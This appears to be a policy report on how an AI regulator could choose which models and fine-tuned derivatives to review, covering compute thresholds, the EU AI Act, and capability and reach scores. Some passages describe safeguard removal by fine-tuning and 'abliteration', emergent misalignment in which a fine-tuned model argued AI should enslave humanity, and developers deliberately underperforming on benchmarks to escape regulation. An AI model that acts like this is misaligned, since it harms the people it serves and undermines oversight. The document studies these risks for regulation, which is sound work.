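The last row of the table describes a relative threshold, which the regulator sets at one-tenth of the largest training run so far. The count stays at about 15 a year because the threshold rises as the largest run grows. When Grok-3 was the largest, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10²⁵, and six of the 25 models with a compute figure in Epoch AI's list would have been above it. If the largest run were 10²⁷, the threshold would be 10²⁶, the same as the fixed threshold in California and South Korea.

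The choice of threshold determines whether the example office can review every model that crosses it. Kumar and Manning start from about 30 models above 10²⁵ in April 2025, so their middle forecast implies an average of about 36 new ones a year through 2028, with more in the later years. Full reviews of 36 models would take 3,600 of the office's 6,000 reviewer-days. At the high end of the forecast, about 75 models a year, the office couldn't review them all even if it did nothing else. Under the relative threshold, 15 reviews would take 1,500 days, and the office could still manage 35, which would take 3,500.

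Relative thresholds also have drawbacks. A developer can't be sure whether its model is covered until it knows how large its rivals' runs are, and rivals keep that secret. One enormous run would also raise the threshold for everyone, releasing other models from scrutiny even though they had become no safer. Erben and colleagues think compute works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because a fixed level of capability is hard to track as training methods improve. That suits a regulator worried mainly about abilities nobody has seen before, but one worried about a known ability, such as giving useful help with a pathogen, would have to keep watching models long after they had dropped out of the top 20.

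### Better algorithms, copied abilities and narrow models

Better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that these improvements are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, there would have been four doublings, a factor of 16, in the three years since EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. A model that would then have needed 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act's systemic-risk threshold, might now need only about 6 × 10²³.

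Heim and Koessler reply that the compute needed for a given ability falls gradually, so regulators have time to adjust. They add that developers with the most compute can use the same improvements, so their models should stay ahead. Both are fair arguments for a threshold meant to identify the leading models. But a threshold meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability would have to fall by half every nine months, and regulators would soon have too many models to review.

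Distillation weakens the threshold more abruptly. A small model (the student) gains much of the skill of a large one (the teacher) by training on its outputs, which takes a fraction of the compute. For example, a student with 8 billion weights might train on a trillion tokens generated by a teacher with 400 billion weights. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, since the teacher's weights don't change.

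Training the student: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.8 × 10²² FLOP

Writing the text: 2 × (400 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 8 × 10²³ FLOP

Under the EU's recitals, the second amount counts toward the total because it was used to generate training data. The total is still less than a tenth of the 10²⁵ threshold. The student would exceed the threshold only if the regulator also added the compute used to train the teacher, which might have been 4 × 10²⁵. A developer that queries a rival's model over the internet may not know that figure.

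Ord describes a version in which the process repeats. A developer lets a model think for longer, trains a new model to give the same improved answers quickly, then lets that one think for longer too. Google DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo Zero this way. After every 25,000 games the program played against itself, its network was trained to match the results of a slow search through possible moves. The program became far stronger than any human, and its final network played at a professional level even without search. Ord thinks it is unclear whether language models can improve as much. The computing would count towards the EU threshold, but in his reading of the Act, oversight begins only when a company puts a model on the European market, so it would not cover a model the company kept for its own use.

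Some indirect evidence suggests that conditions favour this kind of training. Ruiloba Portilla finds that developers are building models that are smaller relative to their training compute, which makes them cheaper to run. The cost of running one standard set of benchmarks at a given level of performance has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year. High-quality artificial training data is therefore getting much cheaper, though we can't tell from his data how many developers use it in this repeated way.

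Adjusting a general threshold would not solve the problem of narrow models. A model trained on DNA or protein sequences might help someone design a dangerous pathogen, yet Epoch AI searched for biology models above 10²⁵ FLOP and found none. Most biology models would probably also fall outside the EU's definition of a general-purpose model, however much computing they used. Heim and Koessler argue that other laws should deal with narrow models. Regulators could also set a separate threshold for them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

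For an office facing a million new variants a year, the largest gap in a compute threshold is fine-tuning. Training the 70-billion-weight model on another 100 million tokens could change its behaviour considerably, yet it takes only 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 0.0007% of the original compute. In the EU, a derivative usually counts as a new model only if its maker uses more than a third of the original's compute. Two derivatives of one base model can have almost identical compute figures even if only one of them still refuses dangerous requests. The office can therefore use a threshold to decide which base models to examine, but not to choose among their derivatives.

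### Spending compute after training

Since late 2024, developers have also improved results by letting models reason at length before answering. The computing a model uses to answer is called inference compute, and training thresholds don't count it. Ord argues that someone could use it to make up for modest training. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP performs like one trained with 10²⁷ when it gets 10,000 times as much inference compute. Using that much for every answer would be far too expensive for a service with millions of users, but a person who needs one dangerous question answered may be able to afford it. If an ordinary answer costs a cent, this one would cost $100.

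Ruiloba Portilla tested the idea on public benchmark results. He grouped models by training compute and, within each group, averaged the ten best scores at each level of inference, measured in tokens. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to reach a score of 70%, while models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. He reports that a tenfold reduction in training compute required about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude), but the two token counts he quotes give a factor of about 14. Both figures probably overstate the extra computing, because smaller models do less arithmetic per token.

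These results are surprisingly close to Ord's example, in which cutting training compute a thousandfold takes 10,000 times the inference, or about 22 times for each factor of 10. Ord and Ruiloba Portilla differ more over how far inference can replace training. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, extra tokens helped less and less, and scores eventually stopped rising. Models with more training did better at every level of inference, so a small model couldn't catch up just by generating more tokens. Ord also expects such plateaus, but he points out that companies are finding ways to use more inference before reaching them. OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model at the time.

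The benefit of extra tokens also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with about a ninth of the compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests how well a model uses software tools to serve customers, the smaller model gained more. If dangerous work resembles scientific programming, training compute is still a good guide to which models can do it.

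His evidence supports keeping thresholds, but it is limited. The exchange rate comes from one score on one benchmark, and the compute figures for most closed models are estimates. He also left out the obvious tactic of running a model many times and keeping the best answer. He did the work on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose proposed treaty to halt superintelligence development depends on compute thresholds, though the conclusions are his own.

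Ord doesn't want to abandon thresholds either, since the most capable models are still likely to use a lot of compute for both training and inference. He suggests that regulators could add a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to reason at length. This would complicate the rules and bring many more models under review. A simpler precaution is to test every model under review with a generous inference budget, because a model that seems safe when it answers quickly could be dangerous when given longer to reason.

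### The dispute over the EU threshold

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't require reopening the AI Act. The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold as technology develops. Almost everybody in the debate agrees that the present figure is out of date, but for different reasons.

France and Germany want it higher, to ease the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July of that year. Epoch AI's list shows what is at stake for them. Mistral, the leading French developer, has two models on it, at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10²⁵. If the threshold rose to 10²⁶, both would be below it. Of the 25 models with a figure, only Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3 would remain above. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, together with a way for developers to rebut the presumption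 of systemic risk. (Article 52 already lets a developer argue that its model is an exception.)

Heim and Koessler give reasons for moving a threshold in either direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because each FLOP yields more capability. Reasons to raise it include evidence that models just above the threshold are harmless and the growing number of small companies that can afford to cross it. The choice also depends on how many people would misuse a model and how well society could cope if they did. Nobody has measured most of these factors well enough to calculate the right threshold.

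The Commission has moved slowly. It planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025. In February 2026 its priorities for the year included a review of the threshold but not work on the other criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note described in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months.

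The EU amended the AI Act itself in 2026, but the Commission had preferred to keep the threshold out of that reform, and in December 2026 the threshold was still 10²⁵. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists the main changes as later dates for the rules on high-risk systems, two new prohibitions and more enforcement powers for the AI Office.

A regulator's own workload is a weak reason to raise the compute threshold. The example office could read 36 notifications a year in 72 reviewer-days, at two days each, and then choose the 15 largest models for full review. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would save perhaps 40 of those days, but the office would lose its early warning of models between the two thresholds. A stronger reason is the burden on developers, who must carry out evaluations and manage risks for every model above the threshold, even if the regulator never reviews it.

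## Deciding which fine-tunes need a review of their own

When someone fine-tunes another developer's model, a regulator has to decide whether to treat the result as a new model. The decision determines who is legally responsible for it and whether an earlier review of the base model is still sufficient. The EU has a rule for assigning legal responsibility, but it is based on the amount of compute used for fine-tuning, which is a poor predictor of how the fine-tuned model behaves.

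### The one-third rule

Under the AI Act's recitals, modifying a general-purpose model can produce a new one, but the Act has no test for when this happens. The European Commission (2025) set one in guidelines issued that July. Someone who modifies another party's model becomes the provider of the modified model, and so takes on a provider's legal duties, only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of a significant difference, the Commission uses whether the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute.

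The threshold is relative because training on the same data takes more compute with a larger model. A fixed number of FLOP would cover someone who modified a large model but not someone who made the same change to a small one.

If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took to train, the Commission instead uses a third of the threshold for that class of model.

| Original model | Line if its compute is known | Fallback line (FLOP) | Modifier's duties above the line |
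|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, no systemic risk | One-third of the original's compute | 3.3 × 10²² | Document the modification; have a copyright policy and publish a data summary for the new training data |
| General-purpose, systemic risk | One-third of the original's compute | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | All the duties for systemic-risk models, including notifying the Commission |

For an ordinary model, the modifier's duties cover only the modification. A company that further trained such a model on medical notes would have to describe what it did and summarise the notes, but it wouldn't have to document the original training. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on the full set of duties, because the Commission thinks the first developer couldn't have foreseen the effects of so large a change.

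The 70-billion-weight model from the previous section took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Suppose a company fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens, roughly the text of 75 novels.

One-third line: 6.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 = 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Fine-tuning: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The fine-tune is 500,000 times below the line. To cross it, the company would need 5 trillion tokens. Under the fallback value it would still be almost 8,000 times below. (The fallback line for this model is about 60 times lower than the true one, so a modifier who knows less about the original reaches the line sooner.)

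According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The Commission accepts that few modifications have this effect today, and expects the number to grow as modifiers use more compute. The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

The rule also applies only when someone other than the original developer changes the model. If the developer retrains it, the Commission regards the result as the same model, however much compute was used, though the developer has to keep the documentation up to date. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's interface, the Commission decides case by case which of them made the modification, and control of the weights may be an important factor.

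The Commission expects a modification above the threshold to change a model significantly, which is plausible. To decide which fine-tunes to review, the office also needs to know how much a modification far below the threshold can change a model.

### What small fine-tunes can change

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards without anyone intending it. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a clinical assistant that researchers made by fine-tuning a small Llama model on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The original model refused 87.0% of the harmful requests in a standard test, and the assistant refused 57.5%. The assistant's score on medical exam questions was only slightly lower than the original model's, at 50.6% compared with 52.5%, so an office that tested only medical knowledge would have missed the drop in refusals.

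*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier studies in which fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety. A filter for toxic training data would have removed none of them.

Some people remove a model's safeguards deliberately. By May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Their makers edit the weights directly, which takes hardly any compute, so lowering the one-third compute threshold to a tenth or a hundredth wouldn't catch them. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a survey of 8,608 repositories, compared 20 modified models with unmodified ones. The modified models complied with substantially more unsafe requests than the unmodified ones, which complied with 19.2% on average.

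The subject of a fine-tune is a poor guide to whether it made the model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) paired 14 medical models with general-purpose counterparts, and the medical model committed fewer violations in exactly half the pairs. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a medical fine-tune of Qwen3-8B gave biased judgments in 13 of 40 test pairs, compared with 6 for its base model, but with so few pairs the difference could be due to chance.

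Training on a narrow task can also cause misbehaviour in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o fine-tuned to write insecure computer code. This model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes argued that AI should enslave humanity. Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the work, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, reports that the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions, compared with 0% for the original.

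The 20% figure comes from eight questions the researchers picked. The rate was 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out. When they trained the model on the same code but presented it as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. Two fine-tunes can therefore use the same compute and nearly the same data yet behave very differently.

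Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights, and usually avoided it by stopping the training early. Larger models were more susceptible. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size when they fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each. They tested eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and measured how far each rate had risen towards its maximum:

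shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model misbehaved in 20% of its answers before fine-tuning and in 60% after, the shift would be 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. The average shift across all datasets and behaviours ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. In six of the eight models, scores on general capability tests changed by less than two percentage points, so those tests would have given little warning.

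Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the differences they found may be due to chance. The result for Qwen3.8-27B may also be due more to the method than to the model, because their adapters did not change an important part of 48 of its 64 layers. Still, both studies found large differences between base models given similar training. If further studies confirm this, a regulator could use tests on the base model to identify which families need closer attention.

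A harmful variant of an image model can need little training. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, found almost 35,000 downloadable variants meant for making pictures of identifiable people. Nearly all were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and people had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of about 2,000 the researchers examined more closely, 96% depicted women, and the descriptions of many variants suggested that their makers intended sexual images. The subjects included an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers.

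Most of these variants are LoRA adapters, which a maker can train in about 15 minutes on a home computer with as few as 20 pictures. At an assumed 10¹⁴ operations a second, 15 minutes of training takes 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about 1/370,000 of even the lower fallback line. Reviewing the base model would show that it can learn a face, but not whose face a variant was trained to produce. An office might do better by looking at who makes the variants, since one Civitai user had uploaded 975 of them.

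### Measuring the change in behaviour

If compute is such a poor guide to behaviour, a regulator could test behaviour directly. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues propose two ways to do this in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

The first compares what the models can do. The regulator scores the original and the altered model on four broad abilities and adds up the differences, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss. If the original scores 3, 4, 2 and 5, and the altered model scores 3, 3.5, 2 and 5.5, the distance between them is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The regulator could use the largest single difference instead, but Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because it accumulates over successive fine-tunes. If three people in turn fine-tune a model in the same direction, the three distances add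 up to the distance between the original and the final model.

The second compares individual answers. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose both models answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2) ÷ 3, or about 65%, of the questions. If they actually agree on 90%, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65) = 0.71. Identical models that are certain of every answer score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. (The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, which makes it more sensitive.)

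The two measures can disagree. A fine-tune might get the same share of questions right as its parent but succeed on different ones, which would lower its CAPA but leave its abilities unchanged. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to compare abilities because the law defines general-purpose models by the range of tasks they can do. Comparing abilities is the weaker choice for a regulator looking for danger, because a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests may be exactly as able as before. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise this and suggest also scoring a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, but leave that to future work. The eight behaviours that Domingues and colleagues tested come close to a profile of propensities.

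Either measure requires testing every variant. It takes less work to predict the change from a proxy, such as the compute used, the amount and variety of the training data, or the number of weights altered. To test the amount of training data as a proxy, for example, a regulator would make many fine-tunes with different amounts, measure how much each one's behaviour changed, and check whether the amount of data predicts the change. The one-third rule already uses compute as a proxy, but the Commission justifies the fraction by the effect it expects such a modification to have.

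A single proxy is unlikely to work for every kind of change. LoRA achieves the same results as full fine-tuning with much less compute. Removing an ability is also far easier than adding one, so the same amount of compute can have a much larger effect when it is used for removal. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest studying the few most popular methods separately. They doubt that anyone will soon be able to guarantee in advance how far fine-tuning could change a model.

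They also set no threshold for how much a model must change to count as a new one. Behaviour changes by degrees, with no natural point at which one model becomes another, and even an unaltered model can give different answers to the same question. A regulator would have to decide how many missed changes it could tolerate and how many extra reviews it could carry out. Nobody has published how many real fine-tunes would exceed each possible cut-off.

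Whether a fine-tune counts as a new model depends heavily on the cut-off and the measure a regulator chooses, as the figures from Domingues and colleagues show. If the cut-off were an average shift of 0.20, the typical fine-tune in their experiment would count as a new model for five of the eight base models. At 0.25, it would for only two. Gemma-4-31B had an average shift of 0.079 but a shift of 0.425 in deception, so a regulator that used the average would pass its fine-tunes, while one that used the largest change would flag them. The result also depends on which questions are used. Across the eight models, training on insecure code produced a score of zero on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, although discrimination had shifted by 0.18.

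*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) summarises a proposal by Hacker and Holweg to sort modifications by kind instead of measuring them. They class new system prompts and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, and jailbreaking, reinforcement learning from feedback and heavier fine-tuning as substantial. This approach should handle deliberate removal of safeguards better than the one-third rule does, but the fine-tuning that removed a third of the clinical assistant's refusals might well count as minor. A regulator would also need to know how each model was modified, and most uploaders don't even name the parent model.

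### Testing the base model for the worst case

*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small base models. At 60 full reviews a year, the example office would need 45 years to review them all. It could instead review each base model by testing how dangerous fine-tuning could make it. If even the worst version does not pose a particular danger, the office can give that model's derivatives only a light check for that danger.

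OpenAI ran such a test before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They made versions of gpt-oss-120b that refused almost nothing, then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

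The effect in biology was considerable. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version did better than human experts. The altered version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one internal biology test and lower on the others. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the altered version performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than a DeepSeek model with web access.

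The hacking version hardly improved. Neither it nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that fine-tuning had not brought the model to the High level in either field.

This is much better evidence about a family than a test of the released model alone, but it probably understates the worst case. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little specialised training data and gave the model only basic tools. They were also testing their own employer's product, and they didn't fine-tune the rival open models they compared it with. The result also goes out of date, because an attacker in December 2026 has better training methods and can train gpt-oss on the outputs of much stronger models. A regulator would therefore need to repeat the test from time to time.

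Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a web browser, so an attacker might get much of the way to the worst case for far less than millions of dollars. For any base model with dangerous knowledge, the office should assume an "uncensored" derivative is close to the worst case.

If the worst version is dangerous, the office's options depend on who holds the weights. When only the developer has them, it can check each customer's fine-tune before allowing its use. Once the weights are public, anyone with the skill can make the dangerous version, and reviewing derivatives one at a time won't prevent that. The test is therefore most useful before release, while the developer can still change its plans.

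Some derivatives need their own review even when the base model passes. A merge may add abilities from another model family. Someone may have trained a derivative for longer than the test assumed, or connected it to tools the testers didn't try. The test also covers only the dangers the testers looked for. The OpenAI study therefore gives no assurance about emergent misalignment, and a similar study of an image model's skill at forging documents would give none about deepfakes.

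Suppose adding a worst-case test doubles the time a full review takes, from 100 reviewer-days to 200. The example office could review 20 base models this way in 4,000 reviewer-days. If each had 500 derivatives, close to the average for Qwen, a half-hour check of all 10,000 would take another 625. That would leave 1,375 of the office's 6,000 reviewer-days for the year, enough for 13 full reviews, without the worst-case test, of derivatives that looked like exceptions. Reviewing all 10,000 derivatives that way would take 167 years. The risk of relying on base-model reviews is that if the office misjudges one base model, it will also be wrong about that model's 500 derivatives.

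### Precedents from China, chemicals and medical devices

China already examines a new model closely once and spends less time on each service that uses it. A company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator. If the service directly calls a model that is already on file, the company can use a simpler registration with the regulator's local office.

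The lighter track makes sense because the underlying model stays the same, whereas a fine-tune changes the model that the authorities assessed. China's system also depends on there being a company that runs a service and can be held to account. Many derivatives are just files on a download site, and the uploader may be anonymous or live abroad. Much of the Chinese assessment also concerns the content of a model's answers, including political content, so passing it is weak evidence of whether someone could train the model to help with a cyberattack.

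The European Chemicals Agency comes closer to reviewing families. It assesses structurally similar substances as a group, and when one lacks safety data, assessors can sometimes infer its properties from the others. In 2022 the agency and national authorities reported on 148 bisphenols, the family that includes the plastics ingredient BPA, and recommended restricting more than 30 of them. Assessing substances as a group makes it harder for manufacturers to replace a restricted one with a similar one that is just as harmful. AI regulators face a similar problem when a hub removes a model and someone uploads a slightly altered copy.

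Chemists have good reasons to expect substances with similar structures to behave similarly, though they still need evidence for each inference. Similarity between AI models is less informative. An abliterated copy, for example, has nearly the same weights as its parent but differs in the behaviour that worries the regulator. Chemical companies must also register and supply data on most substances they make or import in quantities of a tonne or more a year. The maker of a small fine-tune usually has no obligations to the regulator, so the regulator would have to collect the evidence itself.

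The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to medical devices that use AI before the changes are made. A manufacturer may submit a plan with its application for how it will retrain the software and what tests each new version must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release versions that follow it without applying again. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) compares these plans with the EU AI Act's rule for high-risk systems, under which a change that the provider planned and assessed at the outset doesn't count as a substantial modification.

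Experiments with BERT-base, a small language model, show why each new version needs its own test. Researchers fine-tuned it 59 times to detect false answers, changing only the random choices made in training, and every run reached the required accuracy. With no failures in 59 runs, they could be 90% confident that the true failure rate was at most 3.8% (1 − 0.1^(1/59) = 0.038). When they applied the same training procedure to conversations, 20 of 29 runs failed. These were small models and the tests measured accuracy, so the figures don't carry over to safeguards. But a regulator that approved a fine-tuning procedure based on one customer's data could be badly wrong about how well it works on the next customer's.

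An FDA plan also relies on the device having a stated purpose, which determines what the tests should measure. A general-purpose model has no single purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that an AI system can move into a higher legal risk class just because someone uses it in a new field. The regulator would therefore have to choose the dangers to test for and update the list as new ones appeared.

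Pre-approved plans would work best for developers that fine-tune closed models for their customers. The developer holds the weights, sees every fine-tune and can withhold one that fails the agreed tests. The original developer of an open-weight model can promise to test its own updates, but it can't make a plan for changes by people it doesn't know.

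## Ranking models by capability, reach and access

Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and a compute threshold doesn't rank the models above or below it. An office that can complete 60 full reviews a year also needs to decide which models to review first. It can rank them by how capable they are, how many people use them and whether anyone could withdraw them after release.

### The EU's criteria for models below the threshold

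Before the Commission designates a model below the 10²⁵ threshold as having systemic risk, it must take seven criteria into account. Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a copy of the relevant part of the AI Act, lists them:

- the number of weights
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or the estimated cost, time or energy of the training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
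- benchmark results, including how autonomous and adaptable the model is and what tools it can use
- whether its reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, which the Commission presumes once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it
- the number of registered end users

The first three of the annex's seven criteria mostly describe the size of the training run, so they add little to the compute threshold. The only number in the annex is 10,000 business users, and passing it settles only one criterion. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment but gives no weights or formula, so two officials could apply the same criteria to the same model and disagree.

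A developer can ask the European Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if it has new reasons. *Article 52* also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The Commission's page on the article doesn't name any designated models or link to a list, so it is unclear whether the Commission has ever used its power to designate models.

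In 2025 the Commission's Joint Research Centre published three studies by outside experts that could make the criteria more precise. One proposes a capability score, another adds safety tests to that score, and the third counts users.

### A capability score built from benchmarks

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, combine several benchmarks into one number. They choose the weights by principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of test results on which models differ most. The procedure has five steps:

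1. Run a wide range of models on the same benchmarks and put the results in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Standardise each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread, so that no benchmark dominates just because its results vary more.
3. Find the first principal component, the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation as a single number can.
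4. Use those weights to score any new model.
5. Set the cut-off at the score of a reference model that the regulator considers borderline.

Hobbhahn and colleagues tried this on 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (knowledge of many subjects), GPQA Diamond (hard science questions), MATH level 5 (difficult mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The resulting formula was

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

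OpenAI's GPT-4o, their reference model, had results of 73.5%, 43.9%, 47.6% and 90.2%, so its score was

(2.60 × 0.735) + (3.27 × 0.439) + (2.30 × 0.476) + (1.98 × 0.902) − 5.25 = 0.98

or 0.99 with unrounded weights. Eight models scored higher. Mistral Large missed the cut-off by 0.05, and three or four more correct answers to GPQA Diamond's 198 questions would have closed the gap.

The score captured 69% of the variation among the models. The four benchmarks had almost equal weight once standardised, and Hobbhahn and colleagues think a simple average would lose very little. A small office would probably do better with the average, because it could explain it to a developer's lawyers in one sentence. The ranking was also fairly stable. When the researchers left out any one benchmark, about 96% of model pairs stayed in the same order.

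Faulty test runs are a bigger problem than the choice of weights. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest open models of early 2025, came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. In the same table, Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, has a slightly better mathematics result than OpenAI's o1-preview, which is hardly credible. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the exercise a proof of concept with known failures. But an office testing hundreds of unfamiliar models would have similar failures, so it should recheck any score that looks odd for a model's size and training compute.

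To save money, they suggest testing in stages. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. The rest take GPQA Diamond and MATH, with cut-offs of 40% and 45% respectively. Only those that pass go on to the expensive tests, which involve long software tasks. Of the 33 models, 14 would pass the first stage. Eleven would pass the second, if a model had to reach both cut-offs, and nine would score at least as high as GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Pro score of 49.9% was wrong, but it would have ruled the model out at the first stage, before any later test could reveal the mistake.

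Most developers run these benchmarks anyway, so collecting the data takes little extra work. A developer could try to avoid regulation by making its model do badly on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues reply that poor results would put off customers, and that any better result the regulator gets by the same method should count. The risk of losing customers does little to deter a company that keeps a model for its own use, since that model has no customers.

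The score also goes out of date quickly. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as the reference in February 2025, but by July they thought o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. They suspected that by May HumanEval had stopped separating the best models. They recommend revising the benchmarks and the cut-off every six months.

Even an up-to-date score measures only general ability. A model trained on protein sequences can't answer a mathematics question in English, so it would rank near the bottom even if its designs were very dangerous. A chat model and its abliterated copy would also get nearly the same score.

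### Adding safety tests

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes combining the capability score with tests of harmful behaviour. All general-purpose models would undergo cheap capability tests and short tests, such as simulated chats, for manipulation and loss of control. Models would then undergo targeted tests on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control if they scored above a capability cut-off, showed warning signs in the short tests or had a high-risk use such as medical diagnosis.

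The regulator would classify a model on both sets of results, but Vanschoren gives no formula for combining them and leaves the cut-offs to a group of experts. The two stages would save a lot of time. If the example office put 500 base models through the first stage at one reviewer-day each, and 50 of them through the second at ten days each, it would spend 1,000 days. Giving all 500 the targeted tests would take 5,000. (The times and the number of models are assumed.)

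The safety tests are less mature than the capability tests. Vanschoren considers the tests for cyberattacks fairly well developed, but the tests for manipulation and loss of control still at an early stage. On AILuminate, a set of tests covering 12 kinds of hazard, many models gave unsafe responses more than 10% of the time. A strict pass mark would therefore flag a large share of models, including many that pose no systemic risk. Vanschoren also warns that expert attackers can get around fixed tests, and wants specialists to attack the models as well.

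Vanschoren argues for safety tests because a model with modest general abilities can still be dangerous, yet the first stage of the design exempts most such models from the tests that would reveal the danger. The exception for high-risk uses helps only if the regulator knows where people will use the model, and with an open-weight model, even the developer may not know.

### Counting users

Reach matters most for harms that build up across many conversations. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, give the example of a chatbot that tends to argue against AI regulation when asked about it. Millions of such answers could shift public opinion, even though a single one hardly matters. Röttger and colleagues think cumulative harms are almost certainly happening already and that a model doesn't have to be especially capable to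 cause them, though they don't think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe.

They define reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly. Each company that offers the model would report three monthly figures:

- registered users who sent it more than a set number of requests
- internet addresses from which unregistered visitors did the same
- customers who did so through an API, the interface that lets other software call a model

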